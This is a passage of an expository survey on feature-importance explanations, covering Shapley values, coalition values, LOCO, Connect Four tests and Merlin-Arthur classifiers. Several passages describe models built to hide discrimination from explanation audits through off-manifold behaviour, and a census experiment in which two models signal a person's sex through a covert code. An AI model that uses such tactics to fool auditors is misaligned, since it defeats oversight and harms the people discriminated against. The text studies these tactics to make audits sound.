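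The coalition value has one clear advantage over scores: it doesn't depend on which other features count as players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows how much this can matter. Suppose that features A and B are worth nothing separately and 6 together, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, and let v infer unknown features from known ones. The Shapley values become

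φ(A) = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 6 = 4

φ(B) = φ(C) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 = 1

A's score has risen from 3 to 4, and the total for B and its copy, C, has fallen from 3 to 2, although the model's predictions on real data are the same. If B is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and C is a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers, depending on whether they include C. The coalition values remain 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for A and B together. The dual value is less stable, since B's falls from 6 to 0 once C can replace it.

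To remedy this within the Shapley approach, Frye and two colleagues had proposed averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If B causes C, the copy then gets nothing. But averaging equally over the three remaining orders still changes the scores of A and B from 3 each to 4 and 2. Kumar and her co-authors object that the scores now depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

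Their other mathematical objection concerns the characteristic function, and it affects v(S) just as much as any score. Calculating v(S) requires deciding what to do with the features outside S, a choice they describe as a catch-22. One option is to infer the hidden features from the known ones. This can require a separate statistical model for each of the 2^d coalitions, and it may give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The other is to fill in the hidden features without regard to the known ones, which produces impossible inputs. If feature 3 is the product of features 1 and 2, for example, most replacement values for it will contradict them. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that their explanations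 looked fair.

The coalition value v(S) measures a group that someone has already chosen, but finding a good group also requires taking its size into account. If additional features never lower the value, the full set always has the highest value, so ranking groups by v(S) alone would mean reporting every feature.

### Importance alone and importance by removal

The word "directly" in the fourth premise is ambiguous. A group's importance could be what it achieves alone, v(S), or what the model loses without it, the dual value v(N) − v(N without S). In the duplicate example, features 1 and 2 each score 6 alone and 0 by removal. Neither measure divides anything, so the first three premises support both equally.

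A group's value alone and the dual value of all the other features always add up to v(N). In the kiosk example, features 1 and 3 are worth 10 alone, so removing feature 2 must leave the value unchanged. The values of one measure for every group therefore determine the other measure, but the two can differ greatly for any particular group.

Game theorists treat the dual values as a game in which each coalition's worth is its dual value. This dual game has the same Shapley values as the original, because a feature's marginal contribution in the dual game equals its contribution in the original game with the order of joining reversed, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. We therefore can't tell from the scores (3, 3, 4) whether someone was asking about features alone or about their removal.

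The Shapley value of feature 1 is 3, exactly halfway between 6 and 0. Fumagalli and colleagues express all these measures in dividends, which makes it easy to see when this happens:

| Measure for feature i | Own dividend | Dividend of each pair with i | Dividend of each set of three with i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | all | none | none |
| Shapley value | all | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| By removal | all | all | all |
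| Midpoint of alone and removal | all | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If no interaction involves more than two features, the Shapley value is always the midpoint between a feature's score alone and its score by removal. Otherwise the two usually differ, though larger interactions can cancel by chance. In the three-way game, each feature scores 0 alone and 6 by removal, so the midpoint is 3, but the Shapley value is 2.

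For a group that counts as one player, the midpoint is correct if every interaction between the group and the rest involves exactly one outside feature. Features 1 and 2 in the three-way game meet this condition. As a group, they are worth 0 alone and 6 by removal, and their merged Shapley value is 3.

Even where the Shapley value is the midpoint between the value alone and the value by removal, it does not show how far apart they are. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 3 in both the duplicate example and its additive twin. In the twin it is worth 3 alone and 3 by removal, but in the duplicate example it is worth 6 alone and 0 by removal. Reporting both numbers would distinguish the two cases. The gap between them, removal minus alone, is the sum of all interactions between the group and the other features. A negative gap suggests that other features repeat the group's information, and a positive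 gap suggests that the group depends on them. A gap of zero is less informative, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

### Individual, joint and interaction effects

Fumagalli and colleagues build these distinctions into a general framework. They call importance alone the pure effect, importance by removal the full effect, and the Shapley-type averages between them partial effects. They also distinguish the individual effect of one feature from a group's joint effect, which is everything the group contributes, and its interaction effect, which is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the contributions of smaller subsets.

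One of their examples is the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, with independent inputs that average zero. When all three inputs equal 1, each of the five terms contributes 1 to the output. The effects are then:

| What one measures | Alone | By removal | Terms that removal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 3 | x1·x2 and x1·x2·x3 |
| Features 1 and 2 jointly | 3 | 4 | x1·x2·x3 |
| Interaction of features 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | x1·x2·x3 |

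The Shapley value of feature 1 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 includes the separate terms x1 and x2, which their interaction effect excludes. Reporting the interaction as "the importance of the pair" therefore leaves out most of their joint effect.

The framework also shows that existing methods already use both ends. ArchAttribute calculates the joint effect of a group of features on their own. Occlusion methods calculate a joint effect by removal, covering a patch of an image and recording the change in the output. Permutation importance measures the full effect of single features on a model's overall performance.

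The choice can even change the sign of an effect. Fumagalli and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of the film review "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect alone and a positive effect by removal. It seems to suggest a reservation on its own and to help reverse the effect of "bad" in the full sentence. Its Shapley value was also positive, which doesn't show that the word can have a negative effect.

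In a model of California house prices, a district's median income explained almost none of the variance in predictions by itself, but removing it eliminated a large part of the explained variance. Its effect came mostly through interactions with other features, particularly latitude and longitude.

When features are correlated, both measures can be misleading about which features the function contains. In an artificial test, Fumagalli and colleagues used four features with pairwise correlations of 0.9, but the target function depended on only three of them. When they inferred hidden features from known ones, all four had equally high effects alone, including the irrelevant one. Removing any one feature had only a small effect, because the remaining three made up for it.

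Both measures take little computation compared with Shapley values. Each needs only two coalition values for a given group, however many features the model has. An interaction effect for a group of s features needs 2^s values, and exact partial effects need all 2^d values for a model with d features. For a group of three among twenty features, the counts are two for each measure, eight for the interaction effect and more than a million for exact partial effects. A single coalition value can still take a lot of computation if it requires averaging the model's output over many possible values of the hidden features.

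### Importance as lost performance

Statisticians who study a model's overall performance have often chosen removal. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a group S as

importance(S) = V(best prediction from all features) − V(best prediction without S)

V is a measure of predictive performance, such as R², the share of correct classifications, or the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). This is the dual value of a game in which each coalition is worth the best performance its features allow. It can't be negative, since the best prediction from all features need not use all of them.

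The definition concerns the data rather than any particular model, so a feature that is valuable for prediction can count as important even if it plays a minor role in one fitted algorithm. To estimate the measure, one trains a flexible model on all the features and another on all except S, then compares their performance. Williamson and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, small errors in the two models hardly affect the result, because each model is fitted to maximize performance, and near a maximum a small deviation changes performance very little. They used this result to construct confidence intervals, and applied the method to features of HIV proteins that predict resistance to an antibody. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition for groups.

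Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, is a well-known measure of this kind ("covariate" is a statistical term for "feature"). It is the increase in expected squared error when one drops a feature and makes the best prediction from the others. For a group, one drops its members together. Reyero Lobo and his co-authors show that computing LOCO doesn't always require a second prediction model. One can keep the original model, replace the feature with random values that are plausible given the other features, and halve the resulting increase in error. With perfect knowledge of the distributions, both procedures give the same number.

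Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with the Shapley value, which in this setting is a weighted average of LOCO values over all submodels. Their test is a linear outcome: β times feature 1, plus γ times each other feature, plus noise. The table applies it to ten features of variance 1, setting β and γ to either 0 or 1, and adds the value of feature 1 alone:

| Which features are in the formula | Relation between features | LOCO of feature 1 | Shapley value | Value alone |
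|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only feature 1 | identical | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only the other nine | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other nine | identical | 0 | 8.1 | 81 |

(Verdinelli and Wasserman give the Shapley value in the last row as γ²d², which would be 100 here. But ten equal scores must add up to the explained variance of 81.)

When all the features are identical and only feature 1 is in the formula, LOCO and the Shapley value both make feature 1 look unimportant. When only the others are in the formula, the Shapley value still gives feature 1 a high score, and the coalition value of feature 1 alone is even higher, at 81. That value correctly measures how well feature 1 predicts the outcome, but not whether the outcome depends on it. When features are identical, no amount of data can show which of them are in the formula.

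Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and offer little added benefit. They recommend a normalized LOCO, divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, unless the feature is an exact copy of another, in which case it is 0 divided by 0. The correction is less convincing for groups of features, because the divisor becomes a matrix and there are several ways to reduce it to one number. In their own test, the normalized score didn't rise consistently as they added features to a group, whereas ordinary LOCO never falls when a group grows.

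Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, drew the opposite conclusion from the problem of correlated features and turned to Shapley values of predictive performance. Williamson had helped develop the removal measure, but the two objected that it assigns almost no importance to highly correlated features, whereas Shapley values give two identical useful features the same positive score. Williamson and Feng proved that a random sample of feature subsets is enough if its size grows in proportion to the number of observations, but this can still mean training a great many models.

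Removing the correlated features together solves the same problem without an allocation. In the kiosk example, each temperature column scores 0 by removal, but the two together score 6. To find such groups, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, adding the feature most correlated with it, measuring the loss again, and continuing until the group contains every feature. For the Celsius column, the successive losses would be 0, 6 and 10. Unlike the single score of 3, the jump from 0 to 6 shows that the column carries useful information that another column duplicates.

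Whether a score of 0 for one temperature column is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Reyero Lobo and his co-authors give the example of a house's floor area and its number of rooms. Someone interested in unique information should discount both features for their overlap, but someone who wants useful predictors has no reason to. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) make a similar distinction in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. They consider removal appropriate for selecting features, deciding which data to acquire and compressing a dataset. A biologist studying genes that are active together may instead want to know which of them carry a signal, even if each is redundant given the others.

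The two measures help the kiosk owner with different decisions. An owner who pays for all three data sources and wants to cancel one should look at the effect of removing each, which shows that either temperature column can be dropped without lowering the coalition value. The value of each source on its own is the right measure for an owner who has no data yet and can afford only one source, and it favors buying a temperature reading.

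## What does a model output when it sees only some features?

The kiosk owner chose a temperature reading because of its coalition value of 6, which is how much the forecast rises when only the temperature is known. But the kiosk's model can't produce that forecast, because its formula needs a number for each of its three inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that a model specifies a prediction only for the full set of features. Calculating a value for a smaller set requires an assumption about the remaining features.

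The analyst therefore has to build the characteristic function around the model. Let r(S) be the raw output the analyst assigns to coalition S, and define the coalition's value as v(S) = r(S) − r(∅). For the full set N, r(N) is the model's actual output f(x), but the analyst can define r(S) in several ways for smaller sets.

### Five constructions

In the table, x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, and "rest" for the features outside S. A capital X is a random case from the data, and E is an average.

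| Construction | Raw value r(S) | What happens to the hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) | They take the values of one reference input b |
| Marginal average | E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] | They vary as in the data, regardless of x_S |
| Conditional average | E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ] | They vary as in cases that share the values x_S |
| Causal intervention | E[ f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) ] | They respond as they would if someone set S to x_S |
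| Retraining | f_S(x_S) | A new model f_S does without them |

Replacing the missing features with values from a fixed baseline takes only one run of the model per coalition. The baseline can be all zeros, the average case or, for an image, a blurred copy. But a feature whose actual value equals its baseline value never changes the model's output. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a crow get no credit, even if the model recognizes the crow by them.

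The marginal average is the model's average output over many runs, each of which takes the hidden features from a different random case. Because the hidden features in each run come from the same case, they keep their relations to one another but lose their relation to the known features. QII (quantitative input influence), one of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues compare, draws each hidden feature separately, which also breaks the relations among the hidden features.

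The conditional average preserves all the relations in the data. If today's Celsius reading is 30, it averages only over days with a Fahrenheit reading of 86.

A causal intervention, written do(·) in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, represents what would happen if someone changed the features in S. If a script calculates the kiosk's Fahrenheit column from the Celsius column, setting the Celsius value also changes the Fahrenheit value, but overwriting the Fahrenheit value leaves the Celsius value unchanged. Some researchers call the marginal average "interventional" because it overwrites the model's inputs, but overwriting an input isn't the same as changing the world. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

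Retraining avoids invented values, but it takes a separate model for every subset, and r(S) then describes what a training procedure can learn from S, which may differ from what the original model does with S. Covert and colleagues list two variants that take less work. One trains a single second model to imitate the original from incomplete inputs, and the other hides random features while training the original model.

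### One model, several games

*Beyond Shapley Values* uses the model f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 to compare characteristic functions. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The case to explain is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the output is 1.

When neither feature is known, the average output is 0.5. Each feature averages 0, but their product averages 0.5 because the features are correlated. When only x1 = 1 is known, feature 2 still averages 0 under the marginal average, so the raw value is 1 + 0 + 1 × 0 = 1. Under the conditional average, feature 2 averages 0.5, so the raw value is 1 + 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. When only x2 = 0 is known, feature 1 averages 0 under both averages, and the raw value is 0.

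| Construction | r(∅) | r(1) | r(2) | r(1, 2) | Coalition value v(1) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 and −0.75 |

Under the conditional average, for example, feature 1 adds 1.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, for a mean of 1.25. Feature 2 adds −0.5 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, for a mean of −0.75.

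A causal intervention gives the same numbers as one of these rows, but which row depends on how the features are causally related, and the data alone can't establish that. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 1 to 1 raises feature 2, and the result matches the conditional average. If feature 2 causes feature 1, or something else causes both, setting feature 1 doesn't change feature 2, and the result matches the marginal average.

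Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, were early to point out that one model yields many games. They argued that the uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value means little if each analyst can apply it to a different characteristic function v.

Using the coalition value as the definition of importance removes the need to choose between the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and other allocations. But the result still depends on the choice of v, in this example even more than the Shapley value does. Switching from the marginal to the conditional average raises the coalition value of feature 1 from 0.5 to 1.5, but raises its Shapley value only from 0.75 to 1.25. The Shapley value changes less because it averages feature 1's contribution over two orders, and both constructions give the same contribution when feature 1 joins last.

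Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional average is the only construction consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the example, fixing x1 at 1 makes the output 1 + 2·x2. A forecaster who knows only feature 1 should average this output over the values of feature 2 that are likely when x1 = 1, and so expect 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The marginal average gives 1, so its values for different coalitions can't all be the expectations of one consistent forecaster. Covert and colleagues also prove that several other constructions approximate the conditional average, which helps explain why analysts might accept them as substitutes. But their argument is about what a well-informed forecaster should expect, and someone inspecting a model may want to know something else. Critics working with formal logic have also objected to the conditional average.

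### A projection at an angle

*Beyond Shapley Values* objects that the conditional scores contain terms that don't appear in the model. For this model, the Shapley value of feature 1 at any point is

φ(1) = x1 + x1·x2/2 + (ρ/2) × (x1 + x1² − x2 − x2² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation. The formula of the model has no squares, yet the explanation does.

The proposed remedy replaces the conditional average with an oblique projection. Functions of the features can be treated as points in a space where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. The conditional average is then an orthogonal projection, which finds the function closest to f among those that use only the features in S. An oblique projection also gives a function that uses only those features, but it projects f at a slant, like a shadow when the sun isn't overhead. Its direction depends on how one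 splits the space into parts, one for each coalition.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* that such a split exists and is unique if no feature is an exact function of others and the statistical dependence between groups of features stays below a certain limit. Wassily Hoeffding had established the decomposition for independent features, where its parts are the dividends of the conditional average.

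For the two-feature model, *Beyond Shapley Values* reports the scores x1 + x1·x2/2 and x2 + x1·x2/2, which are 1 and 0 at the point (1, 0). These add up to 1, the whole output, whereas the marginal scores and the conditional scores each add up to 0.5, the difference from the average output. The three pairs therefore have different baselines, so comparisons between them need some caution.

The reported scores follow the model's formula more closely and no longer reflect the correlation. This helps someone who wants to recover the formula, but it helps the kiosk owner less, because the owner wants to know how much of the forecast a temperature reading would reveal. The method doesn't cover the duplicate example, because each temperature column is an exact function of the other.

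### The model or the data

The same choice separates the duplicate example from its additive twin. Suppose that the kiosk's model is a sum in which the Celsius column adds 3 of today's extra crates, the Fahrenheit column adds 3 and the holiday adds 4, and that holidays are unrelated to temperature. Under the conditional average, each temperature column is worth 6 on its own because it determines the other, which gives the duplicate example. Under the marginal average, each column is worth only the 3 crates it adds, which gives the twin. Both games describe the same model, but the Celsius column and the holiday together are worth 10 in the duplicate example and 7 in the twin.

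*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing between the marginal and conditional averages according to the purpose of the explanation. The marginal average describes the calculation inside the model, so it suits explaining a particular model. The conditional average describes how the predictions relate to the data, which may be preferable in science.

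A drawback of the marginal average is that models with identical forecasts can get different explanations. In the kiosk example, many models make the same forecast on every real day. One uses only the Celsius column, another uses only the Fahrenheit column, and a third might add 60 crates for the Celsius reading and subtract 54 for the Fahrenheit reading. The marginal value of the Celsius column today would be 6, 0 and 60 respectively. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal explanations can be unstable in this way, differing greatly between two models that are almost indistinguishable on the data. This matters to a company that retrains its model every month and has to justify its decisions each time.

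The conditional average gives the Celsius column 6 for all three models, but for the same reason it can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and the model y². In a rare case both features equal 5; otherwise x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The output in the rare case is 25, about 22.5 above the average. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify this case, so x has the same coalition value as y, 22.5, although the model never uses x. They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. Seven of the features had no influence on the model, but all seven received nonzero scores.

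The conditional average is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the cases in the data that match x on the features in S. If the kiosk's thermometer records hundredths of a degree, today may be the only day with exactly this temperature. The average then covers one day, and the Celsius column appears to be worth all 10 crates, including the 4 due to the holiday. When every value of a case is unique, each single feature appears to be worth as much as the full set, and all the Shapley values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi could cause this in the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise. They found that averaging over cases within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations helped, but the scores changed with the width, and they saw no clear way to choose it. They prefer a fixed baseline, which the analyst has to defend, but under which unused features always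 score zero.

The marginal and conditional averages coincide when the features in S are independent of all the others, because knowing the features in S then reveals nothing about the rest. Miroshnikov and colleagues use this fact to reconcile the two kinds of explanation. They cluster features by how much information they share and treat each cluster as a single player. In the kiosk example, the two temperature columns together are worth 6 under both averages and for all the models above. The value of a group can therefore be more stable than the value of one of its members, provided that the group includes all closely related features.

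### Inputs that never occur

A marginal average or a fixed baseline can create impossible inputs, such as a day that combines today's Celsius reading of 30 °C with a Fahrenheit reading from winter. Researchers call these inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the region of real data. The model's outputs on them may be arbitrary, and any coalition value that depends on those outputs may be arbitrary too.

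Explanations that rely on a model's outputs for unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated, as Slack and colleagues showed by disguising discriminatory models. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, observe that attacks on many explanation methods work by replacing the original model with one that agrees with it on realistic inputs and differs elsewhere. Testing accuracy on real cases won't detect the substitution, but the explanation can change completely.

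Even without an attacker, a search for important features can exploit the same weakness. Macdonald and two colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep an image classifier's answer at "bird" while random noise filled the rest of the picture. The optimized masks formed the shape of a bird's head where the photograph had none. Wäldchen and his co-authors explain that the noise doesn't depend on the kept pixels, so the outline of the kept set stands out against it. A search that can choose any set of pixels can therefore create a shape that the classifier responds to, even if those pixels are all black and show nothing in particular in the original photograph.

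The coalition value of that set is high. The calculation is correct, but it measures the classifier's response to a picture that the mask created. A correct conditional average would probably fill the space around black pixels with more black, and no head would appear. But nobody knows the true conditional distribution of natural images. The same problem affects a common test of explanations, in which researchers cover parts of an image and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same. In such a test, the masks that created new heads performed much better than competing methods.

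### Connect Four with hidden colours

If the problem is that a model was not trained on incomplete inputs, one can train it on them. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta did this with Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. They hid the colours of some pieces but never their positions, so that the program could always find a legal move. The input consists of three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty fields. To hide a piece's colour, they set its entries in the first two grids to zero.

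The programs were neural networks that learned by playing against themselves. One always had full information. For another, the researchers hid a random share of the colours at each turn, between 0 and 50%. For a third, the share could reach 100%. The researchers then tested each network, with all colours visible, in 1,000 games against a conventional program that simulates possible continuations before each move.

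| Colours hidden in training | Win rate against 500 simulations | Against 1,000 | Against 2,000 | Agreement with 41 perfect moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 91% | 39 |
| Up to 50% | 79% | 66% | 50% | 39 |
| Up to 100% | 68% | 47% | 33% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the networks weaker, although the researchers still couldn't beat the one trained with up to half the colours hidden. That network directly gives a characteristic function for each board. v(S) comes from the probability it assigns to its preferred move when it receives only the colours in S, so no one has to invent colours for the other pieces. The network also almost always played better as more colours became visible, as one would hope if the colours carry information.

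To check the explanations, the researchers collected 500 boards on which the network assigned at least 90% probability to a winning move. The pieces that form a line of four with this move should be the important ones. The researchers estimated Shapley values by adding pieces in random orders, but used only contributions to coalitions that already contained at least half of the pieces, because the network had never been trained with fewer. With this restriction, the scores no longer have to add up to the total. In at least three quarters of the boards, two or more of the three highest-scoring pieces belonged to the winning line.

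Including contributions to smaller coalitions made the results worse, even for the network trained with up to 100% of the colours hidden. When more than half of the colours were missing, its choices were essentially random on many boards, so training on incomplete inputs is evidently not enough to make a model's output on them meaningful. The researchers suspect that the best move is poorly defined when so little is known, so training didn't push the network towards a cautious answer. They suggest adding an "I don't know" output, or training a network to estimate the chance of winning, which is well defined for any amount of information.

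The game also allowed a tournament between explanation methods. At each turn, a method scored the pieces by their influence on the move the network would make with full information. The network then received the colours of only the highest-scoring half of the pieces and chose its actual move. Both sides used the same network, so a method could win only by revealing more useful pieces. Each pairing played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

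Three methods shared the lead:

- DeepShap approximates Shapley values layer by layer.
- Guided backpropagation is a modified way of tracing the output back through the network.
- A search for a small coalition tries to bring v(S) as close as possible to v(N).

Plain gradients and two methods that pass relevance scores backwards (LRP and Deep Taylor) ranked below them. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst, possibly because the noisy copies aren't valid boards.

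The coalition search is the entry closest to defining importance by v(S), and it optimizes almost exactly what the tournament rewards. On the boards with a known winning line, however, it did worse than the sampled Shapley values, because it often found pieces that led the network to the right move for some other reason. The search also used fractional colours, which did not appear in the network's training, so it partly brought back the problem that the training was meant to remove. DeepShap and several simpler methods beat the sampled Shapley values on these boards by a wide margin, despite weaker theoretical support.

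Connect Four suits this approach unusually well because a random arrangement of pieces is often a possible position, whereas random pixels almost never form a possible photograph. A network can also guess scattered hidden pixels from their neighbours.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A later method guarantees that the selected features are informative, without calculating v(S). It applies to a classifier that learns to decide from a few features chosen by another program. High accuracy alone doesn't show that these features are informative, because the two programs can develop a code. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. If the selector shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, the classifier can be right every time, even though either patch could have come from either kind of picture.

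Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, prevent this with a second selector. The names in the title come from a type of interactive proof in computer science. The first selector, Merlin, picks features that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class. The second, Morgana, picks features from the same picture that should lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the features and may answer "Don't know!". In the example, Morgana can send the sky from a boat picture and get the answer "island". Arthur's only safe reply to sea or sky is then "Don't know!", so Merlin has to send part of the boat.

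Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not name the wrong class from Morgana's features. The corresponding error rates, e_c and e_s, are measured on test data, each for the class where it is higher.

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features. For one picture, precision is the share of all pictures containing the same feature that belong to the same class. This is a conditional average, with the true class in place of a model's output, so a bound on precision is a bound on a raw coalition value. The theorem says that, on average over pictures,

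precision ≥ 1 − e_c − (k × e_s) / (1 − e_c + k × e_s / B), with k = κ / α

B is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, counting only pictures in which a suitable feature exists. κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures how differently a set of features clusters in the two classes.

A toy dataset shows why κ is needed. In class A, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In class B, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails for only one picture in seven, and Morgana can exploit it in only one in seven. But each fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is 0.5. A given fish appears in one of the six class A pictures that contain fish, and in the only class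 B picture that does. κ is the second frequency divided by the first, which is 6 here.

If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally large and α is 1, the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 0.90 when κ is 1, but only 0.71 when κ is 6. Of the one bit of information needed to tell the classes apart, the selected features then carry at least 0.53 bits when κ is 1 and at least 0.13 bits when κ is 6.

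Its advantage over the conditional average is that it doesn't require a model of the data. Existing methods can train a generative model to fill in hidden features, but Wäldchen and colleagues know of no such model with a bound on its quality. Their own guarantee depends on κ and α. They can't currently confirm that κ is small for a complex dataset, and they assume that both numbers stay moderate. They conjecture that even if a troublesome set of features exists, Merlin would have difficulty finding it.

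One experiment tested whether the system could be made to discriminate in secret. Arthur was trained on census data to accept only men, while Merlin revealed one feature per person and was penalized for revealing sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin revealed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur inferred each person's sex from which feature Merlin chose. When at least 90% soundness was required, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the same penalty. A larger penalty stopped that, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination no longer worked.

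They tested the bound on images of handwritten digits, using the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. They could estimate the true precision by finding other images that contained the same selected pixels. For one "4", 13 images shared these pixels, and all of them were fours. The calculated bound always stayed below the estimated precision, as it should if the assumption about κ and α holds. It was close for larger sets of pixels and far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to fail on one of the two digits.

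The theory so far covers two classes, and the experiments used small datasets. The method also requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain a model that is already in use. An auditor could check a company's Arthur with an independent Morgana, but the reliability of the check depends on how strong that Morgana is compared with the company's Merlin. High precision also doesn't rule out the use of a proxy. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the data for the census experiment because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could have used them to communicate a person's sex.

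## When scores mislead, is the characteristic function or the solution concept at fault?

A score can mislead because the characteristic function measures the wrong thing, or because the solution concept loses something important when it turns coalition values into scores. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, computer scientists who study explanations with formal logic, have examined many such failures. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva rejected Shapley values as a way to explain models, but by 2025 all three blamed the characteristic function and wanted to keep the Shapley value.

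Most of the examples are small models with independent features, where every combination of inputs is equally likely. The marginal and conditional averages are then identical, so correlated features and impossible inputs can't be the cause of the misleading scores.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Calling a score misleading requires another standard of importance to compare it with. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) takes its standard from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Without the minimality requirement, every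 feature would be relevant, because the full set is always sufficient.

Exactly the same features are relevant if one asks which minimal sets of features someone would have to change to get a different prediction.

### A silent alarm

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

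We can picture it as a burglar alarm. Feature 1 is 1 if someone has switched the alarm off, and features 2, 3 and 4 are each 1 if its own sensor detects movement. The alarm rings if it is on and exactly one sensor detects movement (it treats two or more signals as an electrical fault). In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the alarm is on, no sensor detects movement, and the alarm is silent.

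If all three sensors are fixed at 0, the alarm stays silent whether it is on or off. If any sensor is left free, it could detect movement and set off the alarm. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, let r(S) be the share of inputs that make the alarm ring, among those that match the actual values of the features in S. The three sensors are interchangeable, so only the number of known sensors matters:

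| Sensors known | Coalitions | r without feature 1 | r with feature 1 | Feature 1 adds | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

φ(1) = 1/4 × 3/16 + 6 × 1/12 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 = 11/64, or about 0.172

By efficiency, all four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the sensors share −23/64 equally, about −0.120 each. The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

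A relevant feature can also get a score of zero. Suppose a model has three binary features and outputs x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. When all three features are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so every feature is relevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, because it adds 1/4 if only feature 2 is known, subtracts 1/4 if only feature 3 is known, and changes nothing in the other coalitions.

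Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score, as in the alarm. These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across all the functions, the two problems affect at most about 10% and 0.2% of inputs. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables, so the percentages don't show how often trained models have the problem.

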